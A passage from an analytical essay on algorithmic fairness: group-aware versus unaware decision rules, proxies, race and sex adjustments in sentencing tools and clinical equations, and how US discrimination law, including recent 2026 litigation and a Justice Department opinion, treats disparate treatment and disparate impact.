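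Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach raise a deeper doubt about the first premise, arguing that under structural injustice, algorithms alone can't identify relevantly similar cases well enough. Two applicants may have the same record of missed payments, although one paid much higher interest because mainstream lenders avoided that applicant's neighbourhood. If this difference affects future repayment, a better model could include it, and the first premise would require including it. If it doesn't, the objection is that repayment is not all that matters, and a more accurate model would not answer that objection.

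*Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) proposes testing whether a piece of evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. Camera evidence passes this test, but the predictions of a policing algorithm trained on the effects of injustice do not. Punishing people on evidence that fails is morally worse than punishing them on evidence that passes. But the difference is one of degree, so a court would still have to weigh the injustice against the crimes the evidence might help prevent.

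## Whether a rule may use group membership

Both statistical parity and per-group optimality can require a decision-maker to treat two people with the same record differently because they belong to different groups. Many people think this is unfair in itself, and that a fair rule should ignore race and sex. A rule is "unaware" if group membership is not one of its inputs.

Unawareness restricts only the inputs to the decision. A lender could still use applicants' groups while training the rule, for instance to penalize gaps in approval rates, and leave them out when deciding on new applications. It could also record groups only to audit its decisions afterwards. Auditing is the least controversial use because it doesn't directly change anyone's decision, and nobody can check either criterion without group data.

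### What an unaware lender can do

An unaware lender that knows only the scores must give everyone in a score band the same chance of a loan. In the loan example, A has 300 more people than B in the top band and B has 300 more than A in the bottom band, so the two groups' approval rates match only if the lender approves both bands at the same rate. The best way to do this is to approve everybody, which results in 800 errors, compared with 580 for a lender that sets separate thresholds.

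In this example, a rule can be optimal for each group without using the trait, because a given score means the same thing in both groups. The rule needs the trait when a signal means different things in different groups, as with the college applicants whose signal predicted success in one group and failure in the other.

### Proxies

An unaware rule can still use group membership indirectly. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives the example of a bank that is not allowed to consider marital status but predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint bank accounts. If a statistician adds marital status to the model, those two variables no longer help predict defaults. They are proxies, useful only because they indicate who is divorced.

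Suppose the lender in the loan example also knows whether each applicant lives in the north or the south of the town. In every score band, 90% of A live in the north and 90% of B in the south, and where people live has no effect on whether they repay. A lender that wants parity now has a use for this irrelevant fact:

| What the lender may use | Cheapest way to reach parity | Errors |
|---|---|---|
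| Scores and group | Refuse A's middle band | 580 |
| Scores and address | Refuse the north's middle band and approve about 66 people in the south's bottom band | 606 |
| Scores only | Approve everybody | 800 |

Using addresses is much better than using scores alone, but it hurts some of the people whom parity is meant to help. Thirty members of B have middle-band scores and live in the north. The lender would have approved them if it had ignored parity, but it refuses them because they live among members of A.

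Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, studied methods that use the protected trait in training but not when making decisions. They proved that such a method cannot be more accurate than separate thresholds that select the same share of each group. A powerful enough method can reproduce any rule that uses the trait openly if the other inputs fully reveal it. If they reveal it only partly, the method may reorder people within a group according to irrelevant features.

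One simple demonstration uses invented hiring data in which employers hired based only on experience. Men average 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tend to have longer hair. A method trained to equalize hiring rates between men and women without using sex as an input favours long hair. It rejects several short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience and hires some long-haired men with less.

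They also used records of about 9,000 applicants to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had almost equal admission rates, so the researchers simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other information, such as country and academic interests, only weakly predicted an applicant's sex. In the half of the applicants held back for testing, the method turned 43 admissions into rejections, and 5 of those 43 applicants were women. Separate thresholds for men and women gave the same accuracy and slightly more equal admission rates, without changing the order of candidates within either sex.

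The incentives this kind of method creates may be worse than its individual errors. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method favours applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in male-dominated ones, such as machine learning. A woman who enters a male-dominated subfield loses the benefit of a policy meant to bring more women into computing.

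A decision-maker who pursues parity has little moral reason to prefer hiding group membership from the rule, although the law may forbid separate thresholds for each group. None of this shows that a decision-maker should pursue parity.

### Treating people as individuals

The main moral objection to using group membership is that it fails to treat people as individuals. For example, an insurer that charges a careful young man more because other young men crash is making him pay for their driving.

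The usual reply is that every prediction generalizes from a group, such as people with similar incomes and credit histories. A rule that leaves out sex compares the applicant with a larger and more mixed group, which is still not an individual judgement.

This reply shows that generalizing can't be wrong in itself, but not that race and sex are inputs like any other. People have some control over their credit history and none over their race. Employers and lenders have also long used race and sex to exclude people, so a decision based on these traits may be insulting in a way that one based on income is not. These are good reasons to demand a strong justification for using such traits, but they seem too weak to forbid it when leaving the traits out would harm the people the objection is meant to protect.

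The objection is most convincing when the decision-maker could find out directly what group membership only suggests. In Fagan's example, a university wants to admit courageous students. It would rely on a stereotype if it admitted Native American applicants because it assumed that they were all courageous. It could instead consider what each applicant has overcome, which would assess the individual and allow applicants of any race to show courage.

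### Sex in sentencing

Just under half of the women whom COMPAS labelled high-risk reoffended, compared with about three-fifths of the men. If a judge wanted to detain only people who were more likely than not to reoffend, the label would on average justify detaining the men but not the women. A woman detained because of the label could fairly complain that the court had judged her by men's behaviour.

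The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the use of sex in risk assessment in *State v. Loomis* (2016). The judge who sentenced Eric Loomis had mentioned his high COMPAS scores. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the tool took account of sex and because it relied on data about groups, which denied him an individual sentence.

The court rejected both arguments. It reasoned that including sex, if it makes the tool more accurate, serves defendants as well as institutions. It also allowed judges to consider the scores as long as they did not determine the sentence. Reports containing the scores must warn judges that the scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not particular high-risk individuals. That warning is true, but it applies equally to a judge's hunch that people with long records tend to reoffend.

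The court's argument from accuracy depends on how COMPAS uses sex. The parties disputed this, and the court could not establish it because the method was a trade secret. The state said that COMPAS used sex only for "norming", or comparing offenders with others of the same sex. If a score is a person's rank among their own sex, the riskiest tenth of women get the same score as the riskiest tenth of men, although the women are less likely to reoffend. Norming would therefore overstate women's risk relative to men's. Accuracy is a good reason to use sex as a predictor of reoffending, but it doesn't justify ranking women only against other women and then treating their scores as comparable to men's.

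### Race in kidney equations

Doctors usually use the level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) reports that a widely used equation from 1999 raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients, on the assumption that they have more muscle on average. A later version raised it by 16%. Obayemi and colleagues call the claim about muscle a misconception.

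The increase mattered because American patients can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls to 20, even if they are not yet on dialysis. A 16% increase raised a Black patient's estimate from 18 to 20.9, which was too high to qualify. In 2021 a task force of kidney specialists and patients recommended dropping race, and the transplant network began requiring a race-free equation in July 2022.

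The new equation is not clearly more accurate. The table shows the median error of three equations when compared with directly measured kidney function, in millilitres per minute for a body of standard size:

| Equation | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation with race | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high |
| 2009 equation with the race term deleted | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high |
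| 2021 equation, refitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high |

The 2021 equation replaced an overestimate for Black patients with an underestimate of about the same size, and it made estimates worse for everyone else. The case for the change therefore depends on which error does more harm. An overestimate delays help for someone who needs a transplant, while an underestimate brings it sooner.

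From January 2023, transplant centres also had to give back the waiting time that Black candidates had lost. More than 21,000 candidates gained a median of 1.7 years, according to Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation*, which summarizes a study that the hospital group's researchers helped lead. The study associates the policy with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that this increase came immediately after the change and then levelled off. Other candidates must have lost some priority, because priority on a waiting list is relative, but the overall transplant rate rose during the study, which makes any loss harder to detect.

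This remedy for a race-based equation was itself race-based, since only Black candidates could receive the credit. It also depended on old laboratory records. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 potentially eligible patients gained time, while 104 gained none because the centre could not find qualifying results. People whose earlier care was patchy are probably less likely to have such records.

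Underestimates can do harm when doctors use them to set doses. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients in early drug trials. Deleting the race term from the 2009 equation meant that 61% to 163% more patients would have needed an altered dose or been ineligible for treatment, depending on the drug. That version of the equation gives lower estimates than the 2021 equation, so the simulation probably exaggerates the effect of current practice. The National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organizations have nevertheless called for race-free estimates in decisions about medication.

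A better measurement could avoid much of this dilemma. Doctors can also estimate kidney function from cystatin C, another substance in the blood. In the research reviewed in *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, race was not associated with the accuracy of equations based on cystatin C. Like the university that asks about courage directly, a hospital with this test has less need to rely on race.

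### Race as a norm for healthy lungs

Older lung-function equations used race for norming, in the way the state said COMPAS used sex. Doctors measure how much air a patient can blow out and compare it with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The older equations also included race and set a lower expected amount for Black patients. Suppose a patient blows out 3 litres. If the expected amount is 4 litres, the result is 75% of normal, which suggests disease. If the expected amount is 3.5 litres, the result is 86%, which looks healthy.

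Expecting lower lung function in some racial groups is a mistake if it treats the effects of pollution or poverty as normal. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that low lung function has similar implications for mortality regardless of race, and that adjusting for race doesn't improve predictions of clinical events. For such reasons, the American Thoracic Society recommended race-neutral equations in April 2023.

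*Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation* reports that switching from race-based to race-neutral equations increased the recorded severity of disease for 22.8% of Black patients and reduced it for 19.3% of white patients. Whether a worse reading helps someone depends on how it is used. It can lead to earlier treatment or larger disability payments, but it can also disqualify an applicant from becoming a firefighter. Nationwide, the switch could increase disability payments to Black veterans by more than $1 billion a year and reduce those to white veterans by about $0.5 billion. Both kinds of equation predict illness and death about equally well, so accuracy doesn't settle which one to use.

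### A race term that corrects for poorer data

KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of medical specialties have moved away from race-based tools. But removing race can hurt Black patients. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024), Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson studied predictions of bowel cancer among 77,836 adults in the American South, 69% of them Black. Among white participants, a known family history of the disease raised the odds of developing it within ten years by 74%. Among Black participants it made no detectable difference, probably because their family histories were less complete. They were more likely to answer "don't know", and less likely to report a family history even though they had higher rates of the disease.

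A record with no family history is therefore less reassuring for a Black patient than for a white patient. The race-blind model couldn't account for this difference, so it underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for white participants. Zink and colleagues added race to the model and let the weight on family history differ between the groups. Among the half of participants with the highest predicted risk, the share who were Black rose from 66.1% to 74.4%.

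The adjusted model is better calibrated for both groups than the race-blind model, but it is further from statistical parity. The race-blind model put about 48% of Black and 55% of white participants in the high-risk half, while the adjusted model put about 54% of Black and 41% of white participants there.

The evidence that poor records explain the whole improvement is weaker. Among people without a known family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer, which may also reflect differences in screening, access to care and environment. The adjusted model was only slightly better at ranking people by risk. Its main benefit was correcting each group's estimated risk, which matters when doctors use a common cutoff to decide whom to screen.

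### When group inputs make predictions worse

Adding a trait such as sex to a model's inputs usually improves its average accuracy, but can make it less accurate for some groups. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, trained a model to detect sleep apnea with and without patients' age and sex. Including them cut the overall error rate on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the rate for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9% and for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%.

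Adding age and sex to a simple model can make it less accurate for one group if the model adds a fixed amount for each trait although the two interact. In an invented example with 101 patients, adding both traits reduces total errors from 50 to 24, but all 24 are for young women, for whom the model made no errors without those traits.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested the standard way of including group traits in a model on six clinical datasets. In four of them, it significantly increased the error rate of at least one group. When they predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury, adding race and sex reduced overall error by 1.4 percentage points but increased it by 2.7 points for Black men. A model trained only on Black men would have reduced their error by 15.6 points, so the problem was how the first model used race. These group figures are rough because the test set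 contained only about 400 patients.

They recommend using race in a clinical prediction only when there is evidence that it helps, and telling patients if a hospital is collecting race only for auditing. The hospital still needs to collect it, because otherwise it could not have discovered that the kidney model had become worse for Black men.

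## How United States discrimination law treats each criterion

American employers and lenders have much less freedom than doctors to take group membership into account. Two legal doctrines restrict them. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that disproportionately burdens a protected group without sufficient justification. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 applies both doctrines to employment.

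Neither disparate impact doctrine nor disparate treatment doctrine requires statistical parity or per-group optimality. But a disparate impact case begins with a comparison of selection rates, and the ban on disparate treatment rules out the most direct ways of meeting either criterion.

### True generalizations about a group

Disparate treatment can be open or hidden. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) examines 15 American enforcement actions over algorithms. In an open case, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, accused iTutor of using recruiting software that rejected women over 55 and men over 60, and the company settled. The earlier example of the bank that used postcodes to turn away Black applicants is a hidden case. It counts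 as disparate treatment because the bank intended to discriminate, even though race was not an input.

Under Title VII, an accurate statistic about men and women as groups does not justify treating employees differently by sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer required women to pay about 15% more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled that the higher payments violated the statute, which protects individuals. Many women die younger than the average man, and nobody could tell in advance which ones.

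Per-group optimality would favour separate pension charges for women and men. Suppose a pension costs 115 for the average woman and 100 for the average man, and the fund has five men for every woman. A single charge would have to be 102.5 to cover the costs, which is 12.5 too low for the average woman and 2.5 too high for the average man. In *Loomis*, the court accepted accuracy as a sufficient reason to use sex in sentencing, but that case concerned due process, not Title VII.

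### The ban on separate cutoffs

Congress added a stricter rule for hiring tests in 1991. During the 1980s, many public employment offices had ranked each job seeker's aptitude score only against scores from the same racial group, which tends to equalize referral rates across groups. Under the US Code (2011), an employer may not "use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results of" employment tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

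The statute therefore forbids the simplest way to achieve parity, which is to set a different cutoff for each group. If the loan example were about hiring, it would be illegal to use the most accurate rule that satisfies parity, which has a cutoff of 0.65 for A and 0.35 for B.

The ban can also block per-group optimality. In the college example, the best rule selected people in A who had the signal and people in B who lacked it, and an employer could not lawfully treat a test score this way. The ban does not block per-group optimality in the loan example, where a single cutoff is already best for both groups.

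An employer can still replace a test with a better one. Choosing between two tests before anyone takes them seems to fall outside the ban, because it changes nobody's result. However, in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that discarded a promotion test after seeing the results by race.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high school diploma or passing scores on intelligence tests for certain jobs. According to FindLaw, the Supreme Court found that these requirements were unrelated to job performance and disproportionately excluded Black workers, who often had less access to education. The requirements therefore violated Title VII even without proof that the company intended to discriminate. The Court cited census figures for all men in North Carolina, rather than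 for applicants to Duke Power, showing that 34% of white men had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men.

Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case now has three steps, each with its own statistics:

| Step | Who has to prove it | Main statistic | Loan example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific practice causes a disparity | Plaintiff | Selection rates | 80% and 50%, a ratio of 0.625 |
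| The practice is a business necessity | Employer | How well the practice predicts performance | Errors on 26% of applicants, against 40% if the lender approved everybody |
| An equally effective alternative has less impact | Plaintiff | Both of these, for two practices | Depends on the alternative |

The EEOC explains that at the first step, the plaintiff generally relies on statistical comparisons, and the employer can criticize them or offer its own. The plaintiff also has to identify the practice that caused the disparity. If the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, the whole process can count as one practice, which may help plaintiffs challenging a model whose inputs interact.

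The second step is to determine whether the practice is related to the job. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, phrases the question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* as "does it actually measure what the job requires?" A test can pass this step without being the best available, overall or for any particular group.

Disparate impact law can miss a serious failure of per-group optimality because courts compare selection rates before they consider accuracy. The pooled rule in the college example selects half of each group but is wrong about 80% of B. If an employer used such a rule, a claim on behalf of B would fail at the first step because the selection rates are equal.

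Unequal error rates have also come up under consumer protection law. The Federal Trade Commission took action against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition software meant to spot shoplifters. The agency alleged that false matches were especially likely for Black, Latino, Asian and female customers, and Rite Aid settled.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII sets no minimum size for a disparity. The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in August 1978 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016). Under the Guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. If the lender in the loan example were an employer, its ratio of 0.625 would fall below that threshold. The employer could still justify the practice at the second step.

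The ratio of hiring rates does not reflect sample size. If a firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but chance could easily explain the difference. If it hires 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, but a gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Courts therefore also consider statistical significance, and a plaintiff may be able to establish a disparity even when the ratio is above 0.8.

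Under the Guidelines, a test may also be unfair if members of one group typically score lower and the difference doesn't correspond to a difference in job performance. This is close to base-rate tracking, which compares the gap in average scores with the gap in outcomes.

Federal agencies began to abandon the Guidelines in 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its own proposal to the White House. The three-step test is in the statute, so withdrawing the Guidelines would not repeal it.

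Computer scientists often treat the four-fifths rule as the legal definition of disparate impact. Chien and colleagues criticize this and point out that the EEOC has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb". A selection rule with a ratio of 0.625 could be legal, and one with a ratio of 0.85 could be illegal. They also write, incorrectly, that the Supreme Court endorsed the four-fifths rule in *Griggs*, which was decided seven years before the Guidelines.

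They identify a similar mistake about disparate treatment, which researchers often equate with using a protected trait as an input. That definition leaves out the bank that used postcodes.

### Equal results at the end of the process

In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state used a written test to decide which employees to consider for promotion to supervisor. The pass rates were 54% for Black candidates and 80% for white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then chose among those who had passed, partly through an affirmative action programme. In the end it promoted 23% of Black candidates and 14% of white candidates.

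The state argued that this final result cancelled out the effect of the test. The Supreme Court disagreed by five votes to four. It reasoned that Black employees who failed a test that might be unrelated to the job had lost their own chance of promotion, and that promoting other Black employees did not give it back.

*Teal* therefore prevents an employer from using statistical parity as a complete defence. This fits the earlier objection that parity can give a group the right number of places while the wrong people get them. But the decision makes selection rates at each stage matter more, because a disparity in a single test can start a case even if the final hiring rates favour the group. An employer whose software screens CVs before a human interview has to consider the screening separately.

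### Searching for a less discriminatory algorithm

If the employer proves business necessity, the plaintiff can still win by identifying an alternative that serves the employer equally well with less disparity. In the loan example, the rule with 580 errors would be a poor candidate because the lender's rule makes only 520, and because it sets separate thresholds for A and B, which would itself be disparate treatment.

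A lender could raise the ratio to 0.8 without considering group membership by using a lottery to approve about 41% of the bottom band in both groups. This would add about 288 loans and 115 errors, raising the error rate from 26% to about 32%. A court would probably not consider the lottery an equally effective alternative. The plaintiff would do better to look for new information, such as rent payment records, that might identify reliable borrowers in the bottom band. Such information could reduce both errors and the disparity.

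Laufer and colleagues distinguish three purposes of a less discriminatory algorithm. It can be evidence that a firm has discriminated, a replacement that the firm must adopt after losing a case, or a threat that leads firms to search for such an algorithm before anyone sues. A firm searching while it builds a model has only past data, but a court at trial can also see whom the model selected. Selection rates are then easy to calculate, but accuracy is still hard to calculate because repayment takes years to observe and the selective labels problem remains.

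The court also has no fresh data on which to test the plaintiff's alternative. Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court can't rely on performance figures alone and should ask whether the alternative is reasonable. For example, the court can consider how complex it is compared with the original, since simpler models are usually more likely to work on new applicants. This seems sensible, but it gives firms little guidance about how long to search for alternatives.

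Title VII doesn't expressly require an employer to search for a less discriminatory alternative. The plaintiff has to show that one exists and that the employer refuses to adopt it. Some scholars argue that firms should have to make a reasonable search, because many equally accurate models may be available. Several federal and state regulators have told firms to do so. A firm that has the data and builds the model can search far more easily than a rejected applicant can.

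### Credit and housing

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 applies to renting, buying and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 applies to all kinds of credit. Courts have interpreted both as covering disparate impact as well as disparate treatment. The 1991 ban on separate cutoffs applies only to employment tests, but a lender that sets different thresholds by race or sex commits disparate treatment under the credit statute. Age is a partial exception, since a statistically sound credit scoring system may use it if being elderly doesn't count against an applicant.

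The defence also differs somewhat under the credit statute, where a lender has to show that a practice "meets a legitimate business need". Predicting defaults is an obvious example of such a need.

The larger difference is in enforcement. Black and colleagues explain that the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints from people who believe an employer discriminated against them, while financial regulators can send examiners to a lender without a complaint. Examinations suit algorithmic decisions because a rejected applicant sees only one decision and cannot calculate a selection rate. But they cover firms that lend directly to consumers, not the vendors that sell credit scores.

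The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires lenders to publish information about individual mortgages, which lets outsiders look for disparities. For most other loans, lenders don't ask applicants their race. They estimate it from surnames and addresses, so their selection rates by race are also estimates.

### What fair-lending teams do

The lenders interviewed by Black and colleagues usually start by assessing the risk that a model poses to consumers, and they test models for approving or pricing loans most thoroughly. To avoid disparate treatment, they review each input. Some keep green, yellow and red lists of inputs. Green inputs clearly relate to creditworthiness, yellow ones need further analysis, and red ones are forbidden. The lenders also check whether any input is highly correlated with a protected trait.

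The tests for disparate impact vary more. Many teams calculate the ratio of approval rates. Another common measure is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. In the loan example, this is about 0.77 using the standard deviation within each group. One lender compares predicted default rates with each group's past default rate, and regards a model as low risk if it doesn't widen the historical gap. The loan example would pass that test, since each group's average score equals its base rate. The test resembles base-rate tracking and can't reveal bias in the records.

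If a model fails, most teams look for a less discriminatory one by removing one input at a time and retraining. Several interviewees doubted that this works for complex models. A few lenders generate thousands of candidates and choose the one with the smallest disparity among those that perform within 1% or 2% of the original. Others accept no loss in performance. One interviewee had met modellers who would reject an alternative that scored 0.49, against the original's 0.50, on a measure of how well a model separates defaulters from repayers. The same interviewee complained that firms let a model's performance decline by 2.5% or even 5% before retraining it, yet reject a smaller loss when the purpose is to reduce disparity.

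Many lenders also keep data on race and sex away from the people who build models because they fear liability for disparate treatment. One engineer described modellers who had to change a model after a bad result but weren't allowed to see the analysis, so they didn't know what to change. Another lender gives its modellers a tool that estimates disparity but limits how often they can run it, because repeated runs could reveal information about applicants' groups. Black and colleagues think that lenders overestimate the legal risk of modern methods for reducing disparity. Some lenders do use group data to choose among finished models, and their lawyers have accepted this.

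Interviewees said that regulators' examinations motivated this work more than lawsuits did. Even so, executives can reject a less discriminatory model and accept the legal risk. One lender often did no statistical tests on models built from ordinary credit data, partly because its team wasn't sure what it would change. Fair-lending law has made testing routine, but testing doesn't reliably lead lenders to the least discriminatory model they could use. The interviews left out smaller lenders, whose practices may be weaker, and took place before recent federal changes.

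### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched case about hiring algorithms is against Workday, which sells human resources software that can compare an applicant's skills with a job advertisement and report the match as strong, good, fair or low. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none of them. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability.

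Workday does not employ the people its customers hire, but in 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against it to continue because Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegate part of their hiring decisions to its software. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Lin reasoned that whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants is a question common to all of them, even if they have different qualifications and applied to different employers. The order did not decide whether a disparity exists.

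Age claims come under a separate statute with an easier defence than Title VII's. An employer needs to show only that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, and doesn't have to adopt a less discriminatory alternative.

In June 2026 Lin mostly refused to dismiss newer claims, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). One claim is that Workday's software can screen out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in employment history. Workday responded that its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits. That response is relevant to disparate treatment but doesn't answer a disparate impact claim, which is about neutral inputs. The company also said it tests its products for harm to protected groups.

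More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up this group and reject proposed classes that could include millions of applicants. The company argues there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Employers choose whether to turn the features on, and Workday says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that used a challenged feature and nearly 500 that did not.

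This argument concerns causation, which is part of the first step of a disparate impact case. The comparison is weak evidence because most job applications end in rejection or silence with or without AI. The selection rates of older and younger applicants at employers with and without the features would be better evidence. Workday says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained doesn't include it. The judge will hear both of Workday's requests on March 9, 2027.

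## Whether liability for unequal outcomes is constitutional

In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was unconstitutional. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection bars government from treating people differently by race unless it has an exceptionally strong reason. According to the argument, government also can't pressure private employers to do what it is barred from doing itself, and a law that makes employers liable for unequal selection rates gives them a reason to adjust those rates by race. The law would therefore be unconstitutional unless courts narrow it enough to remove that pressure.

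Few people dispute the bar, but people disagree about how much pressure the law creates and whether every way of responding to that pressure counts as racial discrimination.

### From Washington v. Davis to Louisiana v. Callais

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), Black applicants to the police force in Washington, D.C. challenged a verbal test that they failed more often than white applicants. The Supreme Court ruled that a neutral rule violates equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose, not merely because it affects one race more than another. The Constitution therefore requires nothing like statistical parity. But the Court did not forbid Congress to impose liability for unequal outcomes by statute, as Title VII already did, and it left wider use of disparate impact to legislatures.

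*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) showed that the laws against disparate treatment and disparate impact can conflict. When New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters an exam for promotion to lieutenant, 25 of 43 white candidates and 6 of 19 Black candidates passed, so the Black pass rate was about 0.54 times the white pass rate. All ten candidates eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out the results. Firefighters who had done well then sued for disparate treatment and won. Under the ruling, an employer may not discard results because of race unless it has strong evidence that keeping them would make it liable for disparate impact.

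The Court did not decide whether even strong evidence would satisfy the Constitution. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the Court had only postponed the question. He also suggested that the doctrine might survive as a tool to "smoke out" intentional discrimination.

Six years later, in a case brought by the Inclusive Communities Project, the Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact. But it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions, because defendants might adopt quotas to protect themselves. Plaintiffs must therefore show that a particular policy caused the disparity, and defendants must be allowed to explain what valid interest the policy serves.

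The 2023 ruling against Harvard's admissions policy has little direct bearing on neutral tests, because Harvard considered each applicant's race. But the ruling left very few acceptable reasons for racial classification. The main one is to remedy specific past violations of the law.

*Louisiana v. Callais* (2026) is a closer parallel. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act to prohibit certain discriminatory results, and courts had read the amendment broadly for decades. The Supreme Court held that the amendment creates liability only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. People who challenge an electoral map must also offer another map that serves all the state's legitimate aims just as well.

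### The Justice Department's three limits

The Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, carried this approach over to hiring in an opinion dated June 9, 2026. In the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the EEOC's approach is called a "qualified racial-proportionality mandate". It is qualified because an employer can still justify a disparity. The opinion keeps disparate impact only as a way to detect practices that are likely to reflect intentional discrimination, and it limits liability in three ways:

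1. An employer needs to show only that a practice is a rational, convenient or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and high school graduation requirements are presumed to be job-related.
2. The plaintiff must identify a specific practice and show that it caused the disparity, with plausible facts from the very start of the case.
3. The plaintiff must prove that an available alternative has less disparate impact and is equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

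Some of this is already law, since Title VII requires a plaintiff to identify the practice that caused a disparity. The first limit changes the law most, by creating a presumption in favour of the kinds of diploma requirements and aptitude tests that the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. The Office of Legal Counsel replies that intentional discrimination was a serious risk in that case, because Duke Power segregated its jobs by race and introduced its new test on the day Title VII took effect. But the Court accepted the finding that the company had no discriminatory intent and still ruled against it.

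Under the limits, employers would win most disputes about algorithms. Suppose the lender in the loan example were an employer. Its scores cut the error rate from 40% to 26%, which easily shows a rational purpose, and a cut to only 39% would probably be enough. A plaintiff who found a model with half the disparity and an error rate of 26.5% would lose, because the alternative is slightly less effective.

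According to the opinion, only practices with no plausible relation to the job can create liability. Taken literally, this would protect any model that predicts performance at all, even if its owner refuses to replace it with an equally accurate model that has no disparity. Yet under the same opinion, such a refusal is a sign of a pretext for discrimination, which seems to contradict the first rule.

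### What Congress wrote

The wording of Title VII is a serious obstacle to the first and third limits. In *Wards Cove* (1989), the Supreme Court made disparate impact cases easier for employers to defend. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring the employer to prove that a practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity", and said it was restoring the meaning these terms had before *Wards Cove*. A test of whether a practice is rational or convenient seems no stricter than the one Congress rejected.

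The statute also makes an alternative practice a separate basis for liability. An employer that can't prove business necessity loses even if the plaintiff shows no alternative, but the Office of Legal Counsel would require one in every case.

The opinion defends its reading by invoking constitutional avoidance, the rule that if one reading of a statute raises serious constitutional doubts, a court should prefer another that the words can reasonably bear. This rule can justify a fairly generous reading of "necessity", but it is much harder to justify reading "or" as "and". According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson also argue that the opinion misreads the text and purpose of Title VII and mischaracterizes how its standard of proof works.

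Precedent gives the doctrine's defenders only limited support. The Supreme Court has applied disparate impact law since 1971 without holding it unconstitutional, but in *Ricci* it left open whether the law violates equal protection. In 1999 a federal appeals court upheld Title VII's disparate impact provisions in a case against the state of Alabama, reasoning that they help catch intentional discrimination that is hard to prove. But that case was about whether Congress could expose states to such suits, and the court's reasoning is compatible with Scalia's suggestion in *Ricci*.

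The Supreme Court has agreed to review the role of disparate impact evidence in a dispute over school admissions, and Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* reports that the case could affect employment law.

### Whom the opinion binds

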